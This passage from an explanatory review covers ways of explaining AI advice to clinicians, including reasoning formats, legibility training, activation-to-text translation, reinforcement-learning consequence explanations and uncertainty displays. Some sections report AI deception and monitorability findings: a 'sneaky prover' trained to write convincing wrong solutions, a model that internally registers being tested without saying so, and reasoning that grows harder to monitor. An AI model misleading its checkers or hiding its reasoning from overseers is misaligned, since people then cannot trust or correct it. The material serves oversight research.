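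Unlike these participants, a doctor could check an explanation against the patient's chart. A hospital would also be unlikely to buy an adviser that was wrong half the time. Traces made participants more likely to accept advice, which would usually help if the adviser were more accurate, but doctors would then get less practice at spotting wrong answers.

### How the format of the reasoning affects error checking

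Designers can also change the format of the reasoning. In September 2026, Lim, Shin and Hong compared six formats in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, with 50 participants recruited through announcements in university classes. The problems involved arithmetic, multi-step factual questions and logic. GPT-5 wrote every version, and the researchers kept only problems that it answered correctly in all six formats. They inserted a single error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, into some of the traces. Participants had to identify the faulty step or say that there was none.

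A false alarm in the table below means reporting an error in a correct trace. Participants rated how much they would rely on the reasoning on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Format | False alarms | Errors located | Reliance rating | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 | 22% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 | 0% |
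| Plan, followed by its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 | 22% |
| General template applied to the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 14% |

Participants liked the plan best, but they located only 57.1% of the errors with it and raised more than twice as many false alarms as they did with plain steps. They gave the series of smaller problems the most votes for helping them evaluate reasoning critically, but that format had the highest false-alarm rate. If the hospital asked its doctors which format they wanted, it might well choose one that made errors harder to find.

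The false-alarm rates are uncertain because each person checked only one problem for errors, so a handful of people account for the differences. The gap between plain steps and plans in locating errors is much larger. However, each person saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and could compare them, which a doctor with a single trace cannot do. The study also tested only errors that the researchers had written into the traces, and a reader cannot locate an influence that the trace never mentions.

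Participants' trust matched their performance more closely than their preferences did, since plain steps also received the highest ratings for reliance and ease of understanding. But high reliance is well calibrated only if the reasoning is reliable, and Lim and colleagues did not measure how participants acted on wrong advice.

### Training models to write solutions that others can check

Developers can train a model to write reasoning that is easier to check, a property called legibility. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* with a contest between models. A small "verifier" learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger "helpful prover" earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky prover" earns one for incorrect solutions that it accepts. The verifier then trains on the new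 solutions, and the process repeats.

The sneaky prover is meant to stop the verifier from rewarding solutions that merely look convincing. If the verifier accepted solutions because they were confidently worded, the sneaky prover would learn to write confident wrong solutions, and the verifier would have to learn to judge by something else. The verifier is much weaker than the prover and cannot rely on solving the problem itself, so the helpful prover does best by writing solutions that a limited reader can follow.

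During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to mislead. People working under time pressure also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only small models as checkers. But they became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. The same procedure therefore also produced a model that was better at misleading people, and a user who sees only the text may not know which kind of model wrote it.

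Rewarding a model for being both correct and checkable can make it less accurate, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed during training, while the other, the "translator", learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. This improved legibility without reducing accuracy, but the improvement was qualitative, and the paper leaves measuring how much people benefit to future work.

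A legible solution can be useful even if it is unfaithful. If every step of a mathematical argument is correct, the conclusion is correct too, however the model arrived at it. Medical advice can rarely be checked this way. A doctor can check that a patient's lactate is raised, but can't confirm by reading the explanation that the patient would get worse at home. The verifier must also be trained on problems with known answers, and hospital records often don't show what would have happened if the doctor had decided differently.

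### Translating a model's internal activity into text

All the methods so far rely on what the model writes. Asking a model to explain itself produces more writing, which can also leave things out. As a language model processes text, it also computes long lists of numbers called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens to activity in the brain. Translating these activations into plain language could reveal information that the model used but did not write down.

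Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model receives an activation *h* and describes it in words. A second model sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers as *ĥ*. Training makes the average of this error as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

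If the description omits important information, the second model cannot recover it, and the error grows. The trained systems accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, and the descriptions indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit" before it began the second line. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into numbers, and added it to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as they intended about half the time. The method also helped them find cases in which Claude internally represented that it was being tested but did not write this down.

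However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true statements, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. For example, a description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for claims that recur across neighbouring words and confirm important findings by other means.

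The case for tools that translate a model's activations into text is getting stronger as reasoning traces become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the traces of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they are better suited to specialists who can investigate a suspicious description than to a doctor who has to decide about a patient within minutes.

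## Working out the consequences of each option

The explanations discussed so far describe how an AI adviser arrived at its advice. A consequence explanation instead describes what is likely to happen to the patient on the ward and at home. To produce one, the software lists the options, predicts what follows from each, picks out the differences that matter and presents them.

The doctor sees forecasts only for the options on the list. If the list contains only admission and discharge, the doctor will not see a forecast for keeping the patient under observation for six hours and repeating the blood test.

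Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions to take. In each state *s*, the agent takes an action *a* and receives a reward, a number its designers use to score the result. Many agents learn a Q-value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Later rewards usually count for less. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining these agents. Some of the papers explain a whole policy, and others explain a sequence of events or a single choice.

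A Q-value forecasts an option's consequences but combines them into one number. Suppose the hospital replaced its rule with an agent that assigns a Q-value of −6.6 to admission and −11.1 to discharge. The doctor can see that admission scores better, but not whether the difference comes from deaths, complications or the use of beds.

### Asking "why not B?"

A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation to admit a patient may ask why the patient can't go home. Planning software can handle this question by adding the doctor's alternative as a constraint, solving the problem again and comparing the two plans. If the new plan works but has worse results, those results are the reason for the original advice. The reason may instead be that no plan satisfies the constraint.

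Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, adapted this idea to learned policies. In their example, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user suggested:

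*Q_B*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *Q_user*(*s*, *a*)

The bonus is large enough to make the agent take the suggested route, but it shrinks with distance from the state the user asked about, so the agent gradually returns to its ordinary policy. A model of the environment then simulates both routes. Classifiers translate the simulated states into terms such as "next to the monster", and the explanation lists the consequences that occur on one route but not the other.

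When the environment is uncertain, the method can follow the most likely transition at each step. This would be a poor choice for a hospital, because it could hide differences in the risk of death, which matter most. If a patient has an 11% chance of dying at home and a 4% chance on the ward, the most likely result of either option is survival, so the comparison would show no difference in survival. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that the method could instead build a chain covering all possible states.

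In a survey, 82 people saw pairs of example explanations and said which ones helped them most. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave plenty of information. But the survey did not test their understanding, and the right next move in such a simple grid may have been too obvious to need explaining.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that uses video to show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. An agent driving on a simulated motorway takes its second-best action once, then follows its own policy for a few more steps. The video shows the real car and the alternative car moving apart. One weakness is that the agent can often undo a single unwanted action straight away, so the two futures look much the same. In a hospital, this would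 be like sending a patient home and calling her back an hour later. The question "Why not send her home?" is clear only if the person asking specifies what happens next, such as whether a nurse visits the following morning.

A full description can be easier to understand than a contrast, because a contrast requires the reader to keep the alternative in mind. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared complete explanations of a policy with explanations that contrasted it with a policy people already knew. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer.

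### Splitting a score into kinds of consequence

Reward decomposition keeps the different kinds of consequence separate while the agent learns. For each kind *c*, the agent learns its own Q-value, and these add up to the total:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q_c*(*s*, *a*)

Suppose the hospital's designers set the reward at −100 for a death, −10 for a complication of care such as a fall on the ward, and −1 for each night in a bed. The system predicts a 4% chance of death if the patient stays and 11% if she goes home. It predicts a 6% chance of a complication if she stays and 1% if she goes home, and a stay of two nights. Multiplying each prediction by its reward gives these invented scores:

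| Consequence | Admission | Discharge | Advantage of admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | −4 | −11 | +7 |
| Complications | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Bed use | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | −6.6 | −11.1 | +4.5 |

The doctor can now see that admission scores better because of the lower risk of death, and that it has costs.

A real system's table might have a dozen rows. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues shorten the table by finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. The software adds up the disadvantages, then adds up the advantages, largest first, until their total is greater. Here the disadvantages total 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the advantage of 7 in deaths is enough by itself.

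The software also selects a few disadvantages, to show why each advantage in the explanation is necessary. It removes the smallest advantage from the set and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh what is left. Here nothing is left, so any one disadvantage is enough, and the software picks the largest. The short explanation is that admission reduces the risk of death but uses a bed. This set contains predicted consequences rather than facts about the patient, so unlike the sufficient reasons in the section on rules, it does not guarantee the same advice for other patients.

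Each score combines a prediction with a value judgement. A score of −11 could mean an 11% risk of death with a penalty of 100, or a 22% risk with a penalty of 50. If the hospital were nearly full and its managers raised the penalty for a night in a bed from 1 to 4, admission would score −12.6 and the system would recommend discharge, even though its predictions about the patient had not changed. A doctor can tell whether to object to a prediction or a penalty only if the interface shows them separately.

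The table also doesn't show when each outcome would happen. A death within hours and a death within a month may call for different precautions, but a Q-value combines them into one number. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) instead explains an action by the outcomes expected at successive times after it.

### Making the parts describe the same future

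The scores in such a table are consistent with each other only if they are all calculated for the same later decisions. An earlier training method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), doesn't meet this condition because it learns each score as if the agent would go on to maximise that score alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid containing gold and treasure, where reaching the treasure ends the game. The HRA agent stopped beside the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its gold score was calculated as if it would go back for the gold, and its treasure score as if it would take the treasure, so staying put appeared to lead to both.

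In the hospital, the score for deaths might be based on the patient moving to intensive care if she gets worse, while the score for bed use is based on her leaving the next morning. The total would then combine results from two plans that the hospital could not both carry out.

Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by first finding the next action *a*⁺ with the best total, then using that action to update every part. If *r_c* is the reward of kind *c* and *s*′ is the next state, each *Q_c*(*s*, *a*) moves towards:

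*r_c* + γ*Q_c*(*s*′, *a*⁺)

Here γ determines how much later rewards count. They proved that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

The decomposition also helped them find faults. In a simulated moon landing, the designers had included extra rewards to guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. These extra rewards almost entirely determined the trained agent's choices, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

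### Recording expectations during learning

Simulating a trained agent shows what it will do now, which may differ from what it learned to expect. Different futures can have the same value, so the agent's Q-values may not identify the one it expected. If two routes both lead to a reward of 2, an estimate of 2 could have come from either. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) use an example of this kind in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* to prove that one cannot in general recover the expected future from the Q-values afterwards.

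Their solution is to keep a "belief map" during training, which records the expected number of visits to each later state after an action. The software updates the map whenever it updates the Q-value. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its reward and adding the results gives the Q-value. For admission in the hospital example, the map would contain 0.04 deaths, 0.06 complications and 2 nights in a bed, which give a Q-value of −6.6.

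A belief map can expose an agent's false expectations. Yau and colleagues trained one agent to play blackjack using a small, fixed set of past games. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the chance of going over 21 if it drew another card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. The map is guaranteed to match the Q-values if both are tables that start at zero. This guarantee does not hold for deep neural networks, and Yau and colleagues warn that the map could then misrepresent what an agent intends. They demonstrated the method on three small tasks and did not test it with users.

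They call the contents of the map "intended outcomes", but the map also includes side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a stricter test. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good. If discharge carried the same risk of death as admission, it would score −4.1 and beat admission, so the lower risk is an intended outcome of admitting the patient. If discharge also used a bed for two nights, it would still score worse than admission, so occupying the bed is a side effect.

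### What people learned from the explanations

Researchers usually display decomposed rewards as bar charts. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested these charts with 124 students who had not studied AI. At 14 points in a simple strategy game, the students predicted which object an agent would attack. They then saw what the agent did, along with reward bars, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the output), both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

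Only the students who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. Eight students, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed something odd in the agent's forecasts. The agent predicted heavy penalties for attacking its own side, even though it no longer made such attacks when it had a choice. It had sometimes attacked its own side at random during training, and its Q-values still included the penalties for those attacks. Because the bars accurately showed the agent's forecast, they helped people see that the forecast was wrong.

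The explanations did not make students consistently better at predicting the agent's choices. At three of the 14 points, students with both explanations were the least accurate and students with neither were the most accurate. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out which rewards several agents prioritized. People who saw reward bars did significantly better than people who saw only video clips, both in a driving task with 127 participants and in a Pacman game with 159, but they were no more confident. The researchers had trained the agents with HRA, the method that produced the contradictory scores in the treasure grid, so the bars may have predicted outcomes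 poorly even though they helped people identify the agents' priorities.

Amitai and colleagues combined reward bars with their COViz videos and set a similar task. In a study of 115 people, those who saw the combination identified the agents' priorities correctly 64% of the time, compared with 45% for bars alone, 42% for COViz alone and 31% for ordinary clips. In another study, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation and again did best with the combination, at 63%. Yet 53% of them ranked it last, and one called it "too confusing".

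These experiments show that people can learn what an agent values from its predicted rewards, but the participants did not have to decide whether to follow the agent's advice.

### When the forecast comes from past care

Researchers can check a forecast in a game by restarting it and making the agent do something else. A hospital cannot both admit a patient and send her home, so it has to learn from records of what happened to other patients.

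Caruana and colleagues described a well-known failure in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned from the records that patients with asthma had a lower risk than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Sending them home because of their low predicted risk would have removed the care that lowered it.

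A consequence explanation alone would have made this mistake harder to notice, since the doctor would have seen a reassuringly low risk of death. The researchers found it because the model used readable rules, one of which linked asthma to lower risk. Their neural networks were more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

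"If you choose B, this will follow" is a causal claim. Let *Y*(*b*) be the outcome if a patient receives option *b*, let *X* be the recorded facts, and let *A* be the option each past patient actually received. A system that relies on records assumes that:

E[*Y*(*b*) | *X* = *x*] = E[*Y* | *A* = *b*, *X* = *x*]

The left side is the average outcome if every patient with the facts *x* received option *b*. The right side is the average among those who did receive it. For the two to be equal:

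- The recorded facts must include everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.
- Some past patients with these facts must have received each option.
- "Admission" and "discharge" must mean the same care now as they did in the records.
- One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, which fails if admitting one patient takes the last bed.

The asthma model was never designed to compare treatments, so its low risk applied only to patients who received the usual care. But a system that does compare treatments can also go wrong if the records omit something the doctors noticed. Suppose 200 past patients had the same recorded facts as the woman who has just arrived. Half of them looked frail, and doctors admitted most of those, but nobody wrote it down:

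| Patients | Admitted | Sent home | Risk of death if admitted | Risk of death at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 90 | 10 | 7% | 20% |
| Robust | 10 | 90 | 1% | 2% |

Admission lowers the risk for both groups, and would lower the average from 11% to 4%. But because most of the admitted patients were frail, the records show a death rate of 6.4% among patients who stayed and 3.8% among those who went home. With those figures, the system would score admission at −9.0 and discharge at −3.9, so it would recommend discharge. The decomposition would show discharge as better for deaths, complications and bed use. To correct the error, the hospital would have to record frailty or use a trial that assigned patients at random, because more records of the same kind would not help.

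### Plans that AI agents show before acting

An AI agent that books flights or writes code can show the user a plan before it starts. The plan resembles a consequence explanation, but it lists actions, so the user still has to work out their consequences.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people do this. The study gave 248 participants six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of the agent's initial plans were correct and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could only watch. The table shows how often the agent completed a task correctly, for three of the tasks and for all six together.

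| Task | User only watches | User checks actions | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The flawed currency plan put both exchanges in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one exchange. Editing let a few people fix this, but people who edited the correct alarm plan often made it worse. For the trip, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could correct that choice only while the agent was acting. Across all six tasks, the differences between the groups were not significant.

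Among participants who could not edit the currency plan, 80% to 89% trusted it to give the correct outcome, but it never did. Overall, trust matched the quality of the plan only about half the time in every group. That figure probably understates how well people judged the plans, because the measure counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. For example, the plan for repaying a credit card was imperfect, but the agent completed the task 78% of the time when users only watched.

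Even with a high-quality plan, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, usually because it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo, so these error rates are out of date, but people may still trust a neat plan that has a flaw. He et al. suggest that the agent could first simulate the whole task, so that the user could check the predicted results instead of a list of steps before deciding whether to step in.

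The consequences of some actions are easy to show. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that almost all students were dissatisfied when an agent sent an email without letting them see it first, although those who wanted to confirm the email did not want interruptions while the agent searched their files. The study recommends a preview before any action that is irreversible or visible to others. A draft email is a good preview because it is exactly what the recipient will read. Previews are harder to produce for long tasks, where each action depends on the results of earlier ones.

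Giving people control does not ensure that they find errors. Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions such as payments. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that users have to find a problem before they can correct it. They may also check less carefully as they go on. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), many participants checked the system's results less in the second half of the session. Participants rated their trust in language models at 3.6 out of 7 before the tasks, and their trust in the system they used at 5.5.

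Programmers face the same problem on a larger scale. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a deployment in which engineers approved 82% of a coding agent's plans, but this figure does not measure how many of those plans were good. It also cites interviews in which experienced developers said they sometimes saved time on code review by assuming the agent had followed its plan. Waypoint's design keeps the approved plan and attaches evidence of what the agent did, so the developer can compare the two.

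## Displaying uncertain consequences

In the hospital example, the system predicts that of 100 patients like the woman who has just arrived, 4 will die if admitted and 11 will die if sent home. Even if both figures are correct, the doctor's impression of them may depend on how they are displayed.

### Relative risk, absolute risk and icon arrays

Every statement in this table follows from those two figures:

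| Measure | Statement |
|---|---|
| Relative risk | Discharge makes death 2.75 times as likely |
| Relative reduction | Admission cuts the risk of death by 64% |
| Absolute reduction | Admission cuts the risk of death by 7 percentage points |
| Survival | Admission raises the chance of survival from 89% to 96% |
| Number needed to treat | Admitting about 14 such patients prevents one death |

A relative risk is one risk divided by another, so it does not show how large either risk is. If the system predicted 4 deaths in 10,000 on the ward and 11 in 10,000 at home, discharge would still make death 2.75 times as likely, but the hospital would have to admit about 1,400 patients to prevent one death.

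An icon array shows absolute risks. Each option gets 100 small figures, with the deaths coloured in, 4 for admission and 11 for discharge. The doctor can see the seven extra deaths and also the 89 patients who would survive at home. If the designer drew only the coloured figures, the doctor would see 4 against 11, which shows only the relative risk.

Bar charts can exaggerate the difference too. If the bars show survival and the axis starts at 85%, the bar for admission is 11 units tall and the bar for discharge is 4, so survival looks almost three times as likely with admission. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, cite evidence that the scale of an axis affects how important a difference seems, even when the chart marks a break in the axis.

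### Intervals, dotplots and animated outcomes

A patient either dies or survives, so a single probability describes the risk of death. Other consequences, such as length of stay, can take many values. Suppose that the system predicts an average stay of two nights and that, out of every 20 patients admitted, ten leave after one night, five after two, two after three, two after four and one after six.

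An interval shortens this to a range. "One to four nights" covers 19 of the 20 patients, so it is a 95% interval, and a chart might draw it as an error bar, a line extending on either side of the average. The interval doesn't show that half the patients leave after one night. According to *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015), people may assume that every value inside an error bar is equally likely. They may also mistake the ends of the bar for the lowest and highest possible values, although one patient in 20 stays six nights.

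Some intervals describe an average instead of individual patients. With records of 1,000 such patients, a 95% interval for the average stay would run from about 1.9 to 2.1 nights. A bed manager who mistook this for the range of individual stays would often run out of beds.

A quantile dotplot divides the probability into equal shares and draws a dot for each. With 20 dots, each dot represents a 5% chance and is stacked above the number of nights it stands for. The doctor can find the chance of a stay longer than two nights by counting the dots for those stays. Here there are five, so the chance is 25%. An outcome much less likely than one dot's share may not appear on the chart. More dots would show rarer outcomes but would be harder to count.

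Hypothetical outcome plots, or HOPs, are animations in which each frame shows one possible outcome, drawn at random according to its probability. The doctor might see a stay of one night, then one night again, then four. Likely outcomes appear more often, so viewers can judge probabilities without knowing any statistics. However, viewers can be misled if they stop watching too soon. If each frame showed whether an admitted patient lived or died, the doctor would have a 44% chance of seeing no deaths in the first 20 frames.

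Hullman and colleagues tested HOPs with 288 people recruited online. A third saw HOPs, a third saw error bars, and a third saw violin plots, which are wider at more common values. Participants estimated how often a sample of seawater would contain more of chemical B than of chemical A. When the correct answer was 76 times in 100, their estimates were off by an average of 13 percentage points with HOPs, 35 with violin plots and 42 with error bars. With HOPs, people could count the frames in which B was higher, but the answer was hard to work out from the other charts.

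The gap was even wider when the amounts of the two chemicals rose and fell together, because separate error bars don't show this relationship. For a single chemical, HOPs were usually about as good as the other charts, but they were worse for estimating the average when the measurements varied widely. The experiment tested whether people could read probabilities, but did not ask them to act on them.

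### How displays affect decisions

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, asked people to decide when to leave for a bus. They analysed data from 408 people, each of whom used one of ten displays for up to 40 decisions. Participants earned coins for time spent on something worthwhile and lost coins for waiting at the stop. After each decision, they found out whether they had caught the bus. The researchers scored each decision by comparing its expected payoff with the best possible expected payoff, so luck did not affect the score.

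By the last decision, people who saw 50-dot quantile dotplots reached 97% of the best possible payoff, about five percentage points more than people who saw only the bus's most likely arrival time. Their decisions were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance that the bus was still to come at each moment worked nearly as well. Among people who saw a written probability, those told the bus had an 85% chance of arriving at or after a given time barely improved with practice, while those given the time for a 60% or 99% chance did much better.

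These participants got quick feedback on dozens of similar decisions, but a doctor who sends a patient home may not hear for weeks how the patient did.

Kale and colleagues tested both people's estimates and their decisions, and found that different displays were best for each. In their game, 622 people saw a team's predicted scores with and without a new player. They estimated how often the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million in game money for a better chance of winning $3.17 million. The player was worth the price only if they raised the chance of winning by at least 32 percentage points, from 50% to 82%, because 1 ÷ 3.17 is about 0.32.

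People made the most accurate estimates with quantile dotplots. Without a line marking the average, their estimates were off by 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with smooth probability curves, 14.0 with HOPs and 14.8 with intervals. HOPs therefore had no clear advantage over intervals here, although they did in the seawater experiment. When scores varied little, decisions were least biased with curves without the average marked or dotplots with it marked. When scores varied widely, people paid for the player too readily with every display.

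Many participants seem to have ignored the spread of possible scores. Of the 442 who gave a usable account of their strategy, 275 mentioned only how far apart the two sets of scores were. Yet many people who estimated poorly made good decisions, so a hospital cannot choose a display just by testing whether doctors read it correctly.

The width of an interval can also affect how cautious people are. In an experiment reported by Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, participants played grid operators who could cut the power before strong winds started a fire. A correct choice earned 5 cents, cutting the power cost 2 cents, and leaving it on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents. If *p* is the probability of dangerous wind, the average earnings are:

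- Cutting the power: 5*p* − 2
- Leaving it on: 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 5 − 15*p*

Cutting the power is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 0.35. Suppose someone cuts it whenever the shaded interval crosses the danger line. With a 50% interval, a quarter of the possible outcomes lie above the top edge, so they act once the risk exceeds about 25%. With a 95% interval, they act at about 2.5%, which is far too soon. Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people made more cautious decisions with 95% intervals than with 50% intervals.

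### Nurses' use of AI forecasts

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested displays of AI forecasts with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as ward managers or assistant managers. A neural network predicted the demand for care and the number of unplanned absences over the next 30 days. Participants saw these forecasts with and without shaded 95% intervals, which the researchers had drawn by hand to suit the tasks. The intervals represented uncertainty about future demand and absences, whereas *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) studies displays of a language model's confidence in its own answer.

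Participants were good at finding the days that needed a change of staffing, whether or not they saw intervals. The researchers scored each set of answers from 0 to 1, deducting for missed and wrongly named days, and the average was at least 0.94 for every version. But when participants had to find the days with the most or least uncertain forecasts, they averaged only 0.31 and 0.38. Many chose the day when the shaded band reached its highest or lowest point instead of the day when it was widest or narrowest, even though a note explained how to read the band.

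Adding the intervals reduced participants' average confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7, with no significant change in accuracy on the questions common to all versions. Lower confidence would be an improvement if participants had been overconfident. But people who misread the band could not tell on which days to be cautious, and the study did not measure whether participants made better schedules.

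Even when participants understood the uncertainty, some did not know what to do about it. One planner said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to keep extra staff available. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing the bands with coloured risk categories or written warnings, but did not test these alternatives.

### Choosing between several goals

The doctor's options also differ in more than the risk of death. Suppose the hospital adds the option of observing the patient for six hours and repeating the blood test. The system predicts:

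| Option | Deaths per 100 patients | Complications per 100 patients | Average nights in a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Observation | 7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Discharge | 11 | 1 | 0 |

No option is best on every measure, so any ranking depends on how much each one matters. The scores in the previous section used penalties of 100 for a death, 10 for a complication and 1 for a night in a bed. An interactive display can let the doctor change these weights and watch the ranking move. Here is what happens as the penalty for a night increases:

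| Penalty per night | Admission | Observation | Discharge | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.6 | −7.7 | −11.1 | Admission |
| 2 | −8.6 | −8.2 | −11.1 | Observation |
| 4 | −12.6 | −9.2 | −11.1 | Observation |
| 8 | −20.6 | −11.2 | −11.1 | Discharge |

The doctor can see that admission ranks first only if the penalty for a night is below about 1.7. But she could also adjust the weights until her favourite option ranked first, so the hospital might want to record any changes and the reasons for them.

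The existing tools ValueCharts and LineUp let people adjust weights in this way. They work best when people already know their options and goals. *DARE* (Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, 2026) proposes a framework for "ill-defined" decisions, in which people are still working these out. One of its examples is a city deciding where to put shade trees and water sprays before a heatwave, when residents disagree about what would be fair. DARE stands for deliberation, agency, resilience and empathy.

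In DARE, people write provisional criteria, such as prioritizing hot districts with many isolated residents. Software turns each criterion into a rule, applies the rules to the available data, and shows where the rules conflict or data are missing. People then revise the criteria and repeat the process. As the options become clearer, they can rank the options using provisional weights, add criteria that have no natural numerical measure, and mark comparisons they are unsure about. They can also describe an ideal option and see how far each real one falls short.

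Chatzimparmpas and Dimara have not tested DARE with users. They tried part of the method on about five million bank transactions, of which 0.1% were labelled as money laundering. GPT-4o turned a written rule about money returning to the account it came from into code, which flagged 1.92% of the transactions in a sample. If laundering was equally common in that sample, at least 94% of the flags were false alarms. The trial showed that software could carry out the first step, but did not test the ranking display or whether anyone made better decisions. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara say that people without technical training may find the rules too abstract, and that users may accept flawed suggestions from the AI without noticing.

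### What a display leaves out

A display cannot show outcomes that the forecast omits. The hospital's system predicts deaths, complications and nights in hospital, so its display cannot tell the doctor whether the patient will be in pain or lose her job. A clear display also does not correct a bad forecast. If the forecast wrongly favours discharge because the records omit frailty, icon arrays based on it will also wrongly favour discharge.

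Forecasters can warn people about such gaps by stating how confident they are in the forecast. In three experiments with 923 people in total, Fygenson and colleagues found that a written statement of high or low confidence changed decisions about the power supply, and that several designs using visual cues had similar effects. But from "low confidence" alone, the doctor could not tell what was missing, or whether the predicted risk was too high or too low.

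The choice of time period can also steer her. Suppose the original figures counted deaths within 30 days, and the system could also make forecasts for other periods:

| Period | Deaths per 100 if admitted | Deaths per 100 if discharged | Relative risk of discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 days | 4 | 11 | 2.75 |
| 1 year | 18 | 24 | 1.33 |

All three rows could be accurate, but a doctor who saw only the first would probably feel much more pressure to admit the patient than one who saw only the last.

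The alternative to which admission is compared matters just as much. If a nurse's visit the next morning would reduce deaths at home from 11 in 100 to 6, admission would prevent two deaths per 100 patients instead of seven. To reduce the temptation to pick a flattering comparison, a hospital could choose the time period and the list of options before anyone sees the forecasts, then let the doctor add more options.

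## Showing how the system would decide in selected cases

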